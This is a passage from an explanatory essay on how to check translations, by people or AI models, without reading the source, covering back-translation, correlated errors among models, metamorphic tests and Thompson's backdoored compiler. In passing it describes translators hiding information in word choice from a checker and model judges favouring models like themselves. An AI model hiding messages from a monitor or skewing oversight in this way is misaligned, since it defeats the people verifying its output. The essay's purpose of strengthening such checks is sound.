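The signal was fragile. Random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any amount of noise could, and saving the map as a compressed JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. The signal also did not work like a map symbol, which would mean the same thing on any map. Chu and colleagues pasted a tree into a photograph and recorded how the map changed. When they added the same change to the map of a different place, the rebuilt photograph did not reliably show a tree.

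Text can also contain private codes, since the choice between synonyms, the order of a list or the punctuation could carry information that a reader would not notice. The danger is greatest when developers train both directions of translation together, as they do with the natural language autoencoders described earlier.

### Right translations that fail

Translating back can introduce new errors. Somers had an online system translate "Select this link to look at our home page" into Italian. The Italian was acceptable apart from one possible error of gender, but the system translated it back as "Selections this connection in order to watch our Home Page". Anyone judging by the English would have rejected a usable translation. A mismatch does not show which step went wrong, unless one direction is known to be much easier. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements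 by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, assume that translating formal mathematics back into English is the easier direction, and so attribute most mismatches to the step from English into the formal language.

A sentence also has several correct translations, and each of those has several correct translations back, so even two excellent human translators would rarely reproduce the original word for word. The comparison must allow for differences of wording, and how much it allows affects both error rates. *INVAR-Agri* compared particular elements, such as numbers, units and words of obligation, and flagged 24% of unaltered translations before the model had any special training. A few of those may have contained real differences, but most published translations should be right. In a second method, a model judged whether the two English texts meant the same. It treated most pairs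 of "must" and "should" as equivalent, so it missed the errors that mattered most in a safety manual.

Whoever compares the original with the back-translation may do better without seeing the translation itself. Amster and colleagues found that a model making this comparison rejected more correct specifications when it received the formal text as well as the two English texts.

Some meanings cannot survive a round trip even when every translator does well. A translator has to choose one meaning of an ambiguous sentence, for example, and the other is lost. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of language models in 30 languages, therefore leaves out English puns and deliberately ambiguous sentences. For the sentences it includes, it specifies the meaning that must be kept, so "raining cats and dogs" can come back as "raining heavily" and still get full marks.

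### From questionnaires to language models

Social scientists adopted back-translation because they needed the same questionnaire in several languages. In *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, Brislin (1970) had 94 bilingual people from the University of Guam translate or back-translate six essays, working in ten languages. He tested five ways to judge whether two versions were equivalent. Some compared meanings, and others predicted whether people would respond the same way to the original and the translation. Comparing responses requires people who read the target language, but it tests the translation more directly than back-translation does.

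The method became standard, and *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993) recommended it for health questionnaires. Lancaster University's *Back-translation* describes the usual procedure. A bilingual expert translates the questionnaire, people from the new country criticise it, and an independent linguist translates it back. Experts in the original country then examine the result, and the team repeats the process until the meanings converge. Using an independent linguist fits the ranking above. Repeating the process is riskier, because a translator who keeps revising until the back-translation matches the original may settle on stiff, literal wording that is easy to translate back.

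Survey specialists have since become more critical of back translation. Dept, who co-founded a company that translates surveys, points out in *Why back translation is inadequate to assess quality in translated surveys* that a fluent and linguistically correct question may still measure something different in another country. Dept adds that people often forget that Brislin described the method's shortcomings too.

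When free translation websites appeared, users began checking them by translating text into another language and back, and Somers tested whether this worked. In the first experiment, Somers ran four texts of about 100 sentences each through five online systems and back, then scored the translations in both directions with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a reference text. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04, so the quality of the return translation did not predict the quality of the outward one. In the second experiment, which compared three easy texts with three hard ones, the correlation was −0.31.

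A different word-matching score gave correlations of about 0.6 in both experiments, which Somers considered too low to be useful. Somers also acknowledged that both scores reward shared vocabulary even when the sentence makes no sense, and wanted to repeat the work with human judges. In a follow-up, *Unsupervised measurement of translation quality using multi-engine, bi-directional translation*, van Zaanen and Zwarts concluded that round trips could not measure a system's quality, even with several systems combined.

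Recent studies of language models are more favourable. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, compared round-trip scores in seven languages with ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. For six configurations of three models, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.94. They also translated 200 texts through chains of four languages and back into English. On chains of widely used languages, the best model's final English text was acceptable 97% of the time. On chains that included languages such as Amharic and Quechua, this fell to 59%, and the next best model's rate was 32%.

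Skorobogat and colleagues argue that newer models largely avoid the old problems. When an intermediate translation was awkward or too literal, the stronger models tended to reproduce the awkwardness in the back-translation instead of repairing it. The first result from *INVAR-Agri* supports this, since an ordinary model preserved 94% of weakened obligations when translating back. With the same model, though, only 70% of errors that replaced a word with its opposite, such as "on" with "off", showed up in the English.

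The high correlation also gives less support than it seems to for checking a single document. It shows that people tend to prefer models with better round-trip translations, but it is based on only six configurations. A method can rank systems well and still miss many individual mistakes. *INVAR-Agri* cites earlier work in which round-trip scores agreed well with human ratings of whole systems but poorly with ratings of single sentences.

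Burkert and colleagues accept this limitation in their test, in which each model translated 100 English sentences into 29 languages and back. Because the same model worked in both directions, they could not rule out errors that cancelled out, or tell in which direction a failure occurred. Modern models handled numbers, dates and idioms well. They most consistently lost information about who had done what, so that "she dismissed his concerns" might return as "the concerns were dismissed". A round trip can reveal that kind of omission, but not a translation that swaps the two people if the return translation swaps them back.

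*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested back-translation on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Reviewing the fifth whose back-translations matched the original worst would have caught 139 major errors, or 67% of the total, leaving about 68 among the 2,400 translations that passed. Passing the check therefore raised the chance that a translation had no major error from about 93% to 97%. The set had unusually many risky passages, so the figures would differ for ordinary text. A simpler score that didn't use back-translation caught 147 major errors by combining how unusual the source text was with how far the translation differed from other translations of the same passage.

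Some systems now translate their own drafts back into the original language to decide whether to accept them. *MAS-Bai* (2026) translates Bai, a minority language of China, into Chinese. A second model, trained for this, translates each draft back into Bai. The system accepts the draft if a similarity score reaches 0.85 and otherwise revises it, up to three times. Retrying makes a pass weaker evidence that the draft is right. If a wrong draft has a 30% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three independent wrong drafts passes is 66%.

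### Three repairs

Paraphrasing the translation before it goes back can break a private code. Someone without access to the source rewrites the translation in different words, keeping its plain meaning, and R translates the new version back. This should remove information hidden in the choice or order of words while preserving the stated meaning. JPEG compression similarly destroyed the hidden signal in CycleGAN's maps. If the back-translation now matches the original much less closely, the earlier match probably depended on something other than the plain meaning.

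The paraphrase may also have dropped a real detail, so the tester should first paraphrase some translations known to be right and see how much this worsens the back-translations. Paraphrasing does not reveal when two concepts have been consistently swapped. If the translation swaps the borrower and the lender, a return translator that has learned to swap them back can still do so after "the borrower" is paraphrased as "the party receiving the loan".

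Replacing R with an independent return translator exposes such a relabelling. An ordinary translator doesn't know about the swap, so the Spanish contract comes back with its parties reversed. A private code fails for the same reason. The replacement should come from a different developer if possible, and should not have been specially trained on the kind of document being checked. It will make mistakes of its own, and these will cause false alarms. The person can estimate how often this happens by giving it translations known to be right. They can also give it translations with planted errors, to see how many it carries back and how many it silently repairs.

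A third repair is to change one claim in the translation and see whether the return changes to match. If "must" becomes "should" and the return stays the same, R was not relying on that word, and the earlier match was no evidence that it was correct. This test exposes both additions that R ignores and text that R restores from memory. In the decompiled program, changing the comment from "saves a backup" to "deletes files" leaves the binary unchanged, so the successful round trip was no evidence that the comment was accurate.

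This test is worth running on each claim that affects the decision, with a harmless paraphrase of the claim for comparison. The meaning of the return should change when the claim's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does. A change shows only that R uses the claim, not that the claim is true. If the swapped contract went back through its own return translator, exchanging "lender" and "borrower" in the English would also change the Spanish, even though the translation was wrong from the start. The test therefore works best with an independent return translator.

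Even with all three repairs, "my boss" would probably still pass. An independent translator would translate it back as "mi jefe". A paraphrase such as "the man I work for" would come back as a Spanish phrase for an employer, which matches the ordinary sense of "jefe", and changing "boss" to "neighbour" would change the back-translation. The ambiguity is in the woman's own words, and resolving it would take the rest of her statement or someone who knows how people use the word.

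## Comparing independent translators

A second translator, working from the Spanish alone, might have exposed the error in "my boss". If it had recognised the colloquial sense of "jefe", it would have written "my father", and an official with no Spanish could have seen that the two English statements described different men. But if it had also taken the word literally, the translations would have matched, and the official would have been more confident in the wrong one.

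The check is easy to carry out because the person relying on the translations can read both. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy when the translators have correlated errors, meaning that they make the same mistakes more often than chance would produce.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose two translators each get 100 of 1,000 passages wrong. If their errors are independent, the second gets 10% of the first's 100 wrong passages wrong too, the same rate as for the other passages. It gets the other 90 right, so comparing the two translations exposes 90% of the first translator's errors. The remaining 10 errors stay hidden only if both translators make the same mistake, because different mistakes also produce different translations.

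Now suppose the second translator still gets 100 passages wrong, but repeats the first one's mistake on 60 of the first one's 100. The comparison then exposes only 40%. The table treats every passage that both get wrong as the same mistake:

| Share of the first translator's errors that the second repeats | Errors exposed | Passages on which the two differ | Chance that an agreed passage is right |
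|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 90% | 180 | 98.8% |
| 30% | 70% | 140 | 96.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 80 | 93.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 20 | 90.8% |

Each passage has a 90% chance of being right before the comparison, so at 60% agreement adds only 3.5 points.

A high rate of agreement can mislead. All four pairs in the table are equally accurate, but pairs that share more errors disagree less often, so the pair that gives the least protection looks the best. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calls such a shortfall of disagreement a "dissent deficit". It treats the deficit as evidence of shared errors only after allowing for easy questions and unequal accuracy, which can also reduce disagreement.

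Researchers often report the correlation between errors, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 if two translators err on exactly the same passages. If both err at a rate e, the chance that both err on a given passage is e² + ρe(1 − e). Dividing by e gives the share of the first translator's errors on which the second errs too:

e + ρ(1 − e).

With e at 10%, a share of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56.

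### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The classic evidence on independent work comes from programming. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting mechanism takes the majority output. The method relies on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

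Knight and Leveson gave students at two US universities the same English specification for part of an anti-missile system and told them not to discuss it with each other. The students wrote 27 Pascal programs, in effect 27 translations of one source. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared their outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

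Of the 27 programs, 23 passed more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, while the published statistics imply that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. In the preliminary analysis, every common fault involved programs from both universities, so the students had not simply learned the mistakes from the same teachers. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, and that testing may remove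 individual slips more easily than common misconceptions.

Hard passages can produce correlated errors even if two translators have nothing in common. Suppose each translator errs on 2% of 900 easy passages and 82% of 100 hard ones, so each gets 100 passages wrong. The second translator will also err on about 68 of the 100 passages the first gets wrong, and nearly all of those 68 will be hard. If each hard passage tends to be misread in one particular way, most of these shared errors will match.

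*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. It used the original specification and varied the coding agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed on the same test in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected by chance. The most widespread fault was to compute the circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them. It appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies' agents.

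### How often language models share errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349. Each question in the first collection had three wrong options, and when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Most questions in the second had ten options, and two models that were both wrong chose the same one 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

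This 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong, so it measures something different from the 60% in the table. If a second translator also gets wrong half of what the first got wrong, and 60% of those mistakes match, it repeats 30% of the first translator's errors.

Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or used the same architecture. But accurate models also tended to share errors even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. In one case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

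Raw agreement is a poor measure of shared errors, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore calculate

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of independent models with the same accuracy. The result is 0 if two models agree no more than independent ones would. Among 130 models, compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, the measure rose with accuracy. Better models were making more similar mistakes.

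That was still true of much newer models in 2026. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. For translators that err on 10% of passages, this correlation corresponds to the 60% row of the table.

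Adding more such models helps little. By a standard approximation, n judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The three models together were worth 1.4 independent judges, and at that correlation no number of models would be worth as much as two. Ten smaller models and prompt variants, with an average correlation of 0.21, were worth about 3.5.

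All these tests have a limited set of possible answers. A judge choosing between two options can be wrong in only one way, but two translators can misread a sentence differently, and comparing their translations would reveal the difference. Comparison may therefore work better for translation, as one study suggests. In *From Outliers to Errors*, Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026) had four models from different companies translate 1,700 passages of Pali. Three other models then judged the translations that differed most from published human versions. The judges found major errors in 150 passages. One translator had made a major error in 132 of these passages, two in 17, three in one, and all four in none.

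The errors were still not independent. Given how many each model made, two models would have made errors on the same passage only about 4 times by chance, but this happened on 18 passages. One model, Grok 4.3, also made about two-thirds of the major errors, so many of them were bound to be errors that no other model made. The judges saw fewer than half of the translations of those 150 passages, because the rest were too close to the human versions to be selected. The translations they didn't see may contain some shared errors, although a separate check found major errors in only 1.5% of such translations.

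### A compiler that deceives its readers

Anyone who inspects a program's source code and then runs the compiled binary relies on the code as an accurate, readable description of the binary. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can make that description false. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, without changing the program's source code.

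The compiler's code would still have shown the alteration, so Thompson added a second one. When the altered compiler compiled a clean copy of its own code, it put both alterations into the new binary. Thompson could then remove every trace from the code, so reading it would reveal nothing. Recompiling it would not help either, because the altered compiler would reproduce itself exactly. The previous section ranked a compiler first among return translators, but that ranking holds only if nobody has tampered with the compiler. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2010) reports that Thompson used the altered compiler on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed.

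Wheeler's answer is to bring in a second compiler, in a test called diverse double-compiling:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's code with the second compiler. This produces a new compiler, whose bytes differ from the suspect binary because the second compiler chooses its machine instructions differently.
2. Use the new compiler to compile the same code again.
3. Compare the result, bit for bit, with the suspect binary.

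The new compiler behaves as the source code specifies, however its own instructions are arranged. In the second step, it should therefore produce exactly what an unaltered copy of the suspect compiler would produce from the same source code. If the output matches the suspect binary, the source code describes that binary accurately. Thompson's alterations would cause a mismatch because they are in the binary but not in the source code.

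The conclusion depends on several assumptions. The second compiler must translate this particular code correctly and must not carry the same hidden alteration. The suspect compiler must produce the same output every time, so one that writes the current time into its output would fail the comparison even if nobody had tampered with it. The final comparison must also run on a system that the attacker doesn't control. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to check that code for anything malicious.

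The second compiler can be very slow, and Wheeler allows that it may even be malicious, provided this does not affect the result. An ordinary bug that changed the output would almost certainly cause a mismatch, since two unrelated errors would hardly ever produce identical binaries. To pass the comparison, an attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in matching ways. In *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Wheeler (2009) formally proves the method and demonstrates it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and one that was corrupted on purpose.

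### Choosing the second translator

Few translations allow a comparison as strict as Wheeler's, but the second translator should still be unlikely to repeat the first one's mistakes. Running the same model again adds very little. In a test of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 answers from one model were typically equivalent to 1.08 independent answers, and 30 answers from different models to 1.65.

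Rewording the request doesn't help much either. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports how much majority voting improved results when 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. Voting among different models achieved 44% of the improvement that independent errors would have allowed, compared with less than 30% for voting within one model. Varying the prompts made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values.

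Translators from different companies can still make the same errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers, and 0.40 between Google's own models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download. But a weaker translator adds many errors of its own. If the second translator errs on 30% of passages and the correlation is 0.07, it misses about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 48% for a translator as good as the first with a correlation of 0.42. The weaker translator also produces about 321 differences to investigate per 1,000 passages, compared with about 104 for the equally good one.

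A tool that doesn't use a language model is often the better choice, because it shares no training text with the first translator. In the factorisation example from the first section, comparing Ghidra's output with the language model's would have exposed the missing loop condition. Where no such tool exists, models trained on different data are preferable. For neural activations, one option is to use a separately trained network to translate the text back into activations. For formal mathematics, a model from another developer could judge the statement.

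The second translator should see the source but not the first translation or its notes. A reviewing agent that reads a decompiler's comments, for example, may accept their description of the code. Translators that work from the same faulty transcript of a recording, or from a glossary with a wrong entry, will also probably make the same mistake, even if the models are very different.

The most reliable method is to count the errors two translators share on passages whose correct translation is known. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small trusted set of such passages. With 300 passages, a translator that errs on 10% will make about 30 errors. If the second translator repeats 18 of them, the measured share is 60%, but the true share could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. A translator that errs on 1% would make only about three errors, too few for a useful estimate. Butler and Finelli describe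 the same limit for safety-critical programs in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. When failures must be extremely rare, experiments cannot establish that the failures are independent, and the arguments for assuming independence are too weak.

### Differences and majority votes

A difference between two translations shows where an error may be, but not which translation is wrong, and often neither is. The judges in the Pali study accepted as valid 72% of the translations that were furthest from the human versions. It is therefore better to compare the translations' meaning than their wording, especially names, numbers, negations and who did what to whom. In one Pali verse, the daughters of the demon Māra offer to capture a man for him. One model's translation had them threaten to capture Māra instead. Someone who knew no Pali would notice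 that difference at once with another translation beside it.

With many translators, some disagreement is normal even if all of them are good. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that when 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers disagree with it in about 61% of cases.

Someone who can read the source should settle the differences that matter and also check a random sample of the passages on which the translators agree, because that is where the shared errors are. In the 60% row of the table, 60 of the 920 agreed passages are wrong, so a random sample of 60 agreed passages would contain about four of the wrong ones. The rule of three from the section on spot checks applies to the agreed passages as it does to a whole archive.

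When nobody can read the source, accepting the version that most translators agree on can be a mistake, because two translators that share an error will outvote a third that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so the vote often discarded a correct answer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, show mathematically that shared errors set a minimum error rate for a majority vote, however many models take part.

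Voting reduces errors on average. When Ron and colleagues combined their 48 programs into every possible group of three, majority voting cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. Most of that gain came from outvoting a few very bad programs. The worst single program failed 10,469 tests, while the worst group failed 419. At least two programs failed together within each programming language on the same number of tests, 419, because voting removed individual failures but not shared ones. Voting may be good enough for a large batch of routine documents, but when a decision depends on one passage, a lone dissenting translation deserves investigation even if ten others agree.

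Translators can also explain their readings to each other. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) found that when AI agents could read each other's reasoning as they worked, a minority could often correct a majority instructed to favour a wrong answer. A majority that has honestly misread a passage may respond differently. Translators should exchange explanations only after each has delivered its blind version, because earlier contact would make their agreement weaker evidence that the translation is right.

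Using another model to choose between the translations brings back correlated errors. Goel and colleagues found that model judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. One Qwen judge rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the same questions. A model that settles disputes between translators should therefore be unrelated to all of them, and somebody should first test it on disputes with known answers.

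## Testing a translation for consistency without reading the source

A consistency probe needs only one translator, so it can be used when no other translator can handle the source or when all the available ones make the same errors. The person relying on the translation collects several outputs from that translator and checks whether they contradict each other or facts known from elsewhere.

A contradiction proves that there is an error but doesn't show where it is. In the Pashto speaker's asylum case, the judge blamed her for a contradiction that the translation software had caused.

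### Four kinds of probe

| Probe | What should hold | A wrong translation that still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the translation | All versions have the same meaning | One with an error that the translator makes every time |
| Translate overlapping pieces separately | Shared passages have the same meaning in each piece | One that misreads a word in every context |
| Change the source in a known way | The translation changes to match | One that always swaps two parties |
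| Check names, dates and sums | They fit each other and outside facts | One that replaces a detail with another that fits equally well |

Translating the same text more than once works best for catching guesses. Suppose a model cannot make out a year in a scanned letter and picks one of five plausible years at random. Two runs will give the same year one time in five, and three runs one time in 25. Each run must be a new request, because a model that can see its first version may copy it. The model's settings must also allow some randomness, or the runs will be almost identical whether they are right or wrong. Disagreement between runs is worth investigating, but errors of understanding usually recur in every run, so agreement is only weak evidence that the translation is correct.

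The person might send the translator overlapping pieces in separate requests, such as pages 1–10, 6–15 and 11–20. Pages 6–15 then each have two translations, made with different surrounding text. If the surrounding text led the translator to invent something, the two translations will often differ there. *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020) applied the same idea to phrases, which should usually be translated the same way in different sentences. Its method found 123 wrong translations by Google Translate and 142 by Bing Microsoft Translator, though these counts do not show how many errors it missed. Some differences are false alarms, for example when a piece begins just after the sentence that explains who "she" is.

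Comparing two translations of the same text can reveal some errors but miss others. *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) includes two GPT-5 translations into English of a Santali Wikipedia article about a disused railway in the Indian city of Patna, one made from the whole article and the other a paragraph at a time. Where one has July 2004, the other has July 2005, so at least one is wrong. Both say that passenger trains started in 1974, but the English Wikipedia article says that they continued until 1974. The two Wikipedia articles are not exact translations of each other, so the Santali may say "started". But if GPT-5 mistranslated it, it made the same mistake both times, and comparing the translations would not reveal it.

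### Changing the source on purpose

Software testers often have to test programs without knowing the correct output. One solution is metamorphic testing, which *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) describes as generating new test cases from existing ones and looking for violations of the relations that should hold between the outputs. For example, a program that calculates sines should give the same answer for 40 and 140 degrees, and a tester can check this without knowing the sine of either.

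*SemMT* (2020) gives the example pair "Mike loves to eat KFC" and "Mouse loves to eat KFC". Only the subject differs, so the rest of the two translations should normally match. If the verb also changes, one of the translations is probably wrong, but the test does not show which. Other tests allow larger changes. *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation* (2023) describes one in which adding an optional phrase to a sentence should not change the structure of the rest of its translation. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) describes another in which sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. A translator that gives the same English for "must" and "should" fails that test.

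Someone who cannot read the source can often still recognise numerals and names in it, even in an unfamiliar script. They can change a 12 to a 19, or exchange two names throughout a letter, and have the letter translated again. If the new translation still has the old number, the translator did not take it from the letter.

Deleting a paragraph from the source and translating it again can reveal omissions, which are otherwise hard to find. If the translation stays the same, either the translator had already left that paragraph out or the paragraph repeated something said elsewhere. Replacing the paragraph with meaningless symbols tests for confabulation, because a good translator should report that it cannot read them.

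These relations have exceptions. Replacing a man's name with a woman's can change pronouns and verb endings, and "Mouse" could be an animal or a nickname. A translator that makes the same mistake every time can also pass the test. If it always swaps "lender" and "borrower", exchanging the parties' names in the Spanish contract still exchanges them in the English, as the test requires.

### Checking names, dates and sums

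The checker lists every person, place, date and amount in the translation, then checks whether ages fit birth dates, whether items add up to the stated total, and whether dates fall on the stated weekdays, such as whether 12 June 2023 was a Monday. A wrong date matches the stated weekday only about one time in seven, unless the translator changed the date or the weekday to make them agree.

GPT-4, an older model, turned the Santali railway article into a long account of the Sarna religion. The account stays on one subject and has headings like those of a real article, but its numbers contradict each other. It gives the number of believers in the country as 4,673,848 and later gives the country's total population as 1,437,723. A reader who doesn't know Santali could reject the translation based on those figures alone.

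A translation's agreement with outside facts is stronger evidence that it is accurate when the translator could not have supplied those facts from memory. A language model may fill in the date of a famous battle even if the letter gives a different one, but it cannot do this with admission dates from a hospital's private register. Mistakes in the source can also make a consistency check misleading. If a witness added up a bill incorrectly, a faithful translation keeps the wrong total, but a translation that corrects it would pass the check.

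Similar checks exist for sources other than documents. Researchers look for claims that recur across explanations of a model's activations at several points in a text, and mathematicians test a formal definition by proving simple properties it should have.

### Testing whether the order makes sense

Judging whether a translation makes sense as a whole is a much weaker test. *Multilingual KokoroChat* (2026), a study of translated Japanese counselling dialogues, had raters read the four preceding turns, without seeing the Japanese, and choose the more natural and fitting of two translations. This is a reasonable way to measure naturalness, but raters could prefer a mistranslation in which the client cannot eat to a correct translation in which the client cannot sleep.

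Paradise and colleagues found that AI judges can make the same mistake. They had a model score whole-article translations by GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini without a reference translation. More than 94% of each model's translations scored at least 90 out of 100, and GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-5. Yet many of GPT-4o-mini's high-scoring translations got 0 when a model compared them with the English article.

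Their alternative, ShufflEval, is intended for translators of animal communication, such as the calls of sperm whales, where nobody can supply a correct translation. It works as follows:

1. Divide the source into turns of a conversation, or into paragraphs.
2. Translate each turn separately, so that the translator never sees the others.
3. Ask a judge whether the translated turns make more sense in their original order or in a shuffled one.
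4. Repeat with other shuffles and record how often the judge prefers the original order.

With k turns there are k! possible orders, so the full score is

(number of shuffled orders less plausible than the original) / (k! − 1).

Six paragraphs can be shuffled into 719 other orders. Paradise and colleagues tested ten of these, chosen at random. They presented each pair of orders twice, switching which came first, because some judges favour the first option. Guessing would give a score of 0.5.

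The order of turns matters in many conversations. In one invented example, a young whale asks its mother to go for a dive, she objects that they surfaced only ten breaths ago, and the young one insists that it was fifty. The replies make little sense in any other order. If a translator ignores the calls and invents each turn separately, the turns have no natural order and the judge can only guess. But a low score doesn't prove that a translation is bad, because even a perfect translator can score 0.5, no better than guessing, if the animals' messages do not depend on each other. Paradise and colleagues give the example of cows that keep repeating where they are and that they are hungry.

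The turns must be translated separately because a translator that sees the whole source can invent a coherent story, which would also make more sense in order. When GPT-4 translated all six paragraphs at once, it produced a consistent article on the Sarna religion. When it translated them one at a time, the first was about a famine, the second about the International Day of the Disappeared and the third about dreams. GPT-5's six paragraphs were all about the railway.

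An invented translation can still get a perfect score by luck. ShufflEval compares the original order with ten shuffles, so if the paragraphs have no real order, the original will come out best about 9% of the time. The chance of this happening with two separate texts is below 1%. This makes ShufflEval a strong test for translations that are entirely invented, provided the turns contain no other clue to their order. Paradise and colleagues point out that if every turn began with a number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly, though anyone reading the output would notice the problem.

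Small errors are much more likely to go undetected, because a wrong date, or "my boss" in place of "my father", usually doesn't make the order of a conversation less clear.

### How well the shuffle score tracks quality

To test the method, Paradise and colleagues needed sources with known translations. They took 100 Wikipedia articles, ten in each of ten languages with little digital text, and had 15 OpenAI models translate the first six paragraphs of each. GPT-5 judged the order of the translated paragraphs. On untranslated English paragraphs, it picked the right order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. Separately, GPT-4 scored each translation against the English article.

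Across all 1,500 combinations of article and translator, the correlation between the shuffle score and the reference score was 0.54, which means the shuffle score accounts for only about 29% of the variation in the reference score. Averaging the scores for each translator raised the correlation to 0.96, and averaging them for each language raised it to 0.86. Averaging removes much of the noise, some of which arose because the English articles were not exact translations. The translators also ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to achieve. The method therefore looks useful for choosing a translator, but less so for deciding whether to accept a single document.

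Whale communication may be far less like English than any human language is, so the researchers had GPT-5 invent ten languages for imaginary aliens, including one whose speakers communicate by rearranging organs that orbit their bodies. The correlation was 0.78 by translator and 0.94 by language. These results are weaker evidence about whales, because the translators received a full description of each language, which nobody has for whale calls. GPT-5 also wrote the texts, translated them and judged the results.

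### Why wrong translators run into nonsense

An earlier theory helps explain why a translation's plausibility can be evidence that it is correct. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, asked when a computer could learn to translate without examples of correct translation. Their method considers many candidate translators and picks the one whose output is most plausible in the target language.

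In one of their simplified models, some statements are nonsense in any language, such as a claim to have died three times tomorrow. Suppose a share α of possible texts is nonsense and a candidate mistranslates a share ε of passages. Each passage then has a chance of about αε of coming out as nonsense, so the candidate gets through m passages without producing any with probability

(1 − αε)ᵐ ≈ e^(−αεm).

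If there are N candidates, the expected number of such bad translators that survive is at most N times this. It falls below 1 when

ε > ln N / (αm).

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a theorem of the same form, apart from a constant and a limit set by the size of the source language. With a million candidates, 10,000 passages and 10% nonsense, the test would probably rule out every translator that is wrong on more than about 1.4% of passages. But the number of candidates, N, grows exponentially with the number of bits needed to describe a translator. A modern language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary archive.

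The theory also shows why it matters to translate paragraphs separately. Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a different adversary mistranslating each paragraph while trying to keep the whole text plausible. In their example, a whale returns from a reef and reports seeing many sea turtles there. If only the first adversary changes "reef" to "ocean basin", the paragraphs become inconsistent and the text is about 10,000 times less likely than the correct translation, by GPT-3's estimate. If all the adversaries make the change, the paragraphs are consistent, but the text is still about 1,000 times less likely, presumably because turtles do not gather in the deep ocean. Such mistranslations become harder to keep plausible over many texts.

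A reader can use the same kind of knowledge to catch the loan contracts that passed every round trip with borrower and lender swapped. In those translations, the borrower hands over the money and the lender pays it back with interest, which contradicts what a loan is. This check might miss a swap of two brothers in an account of a quarrel, because the story could make sense either way.

In a second model, each language describes a network of facts, such as which animals eat which. A learner could guess that the Welsh "siarc" means "shark" because each appears twice in a single sentence, one about sharks eating sharks. Goldwasser and colleagues' upper bound on the error includes a term of the order of

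log n / (α²d),

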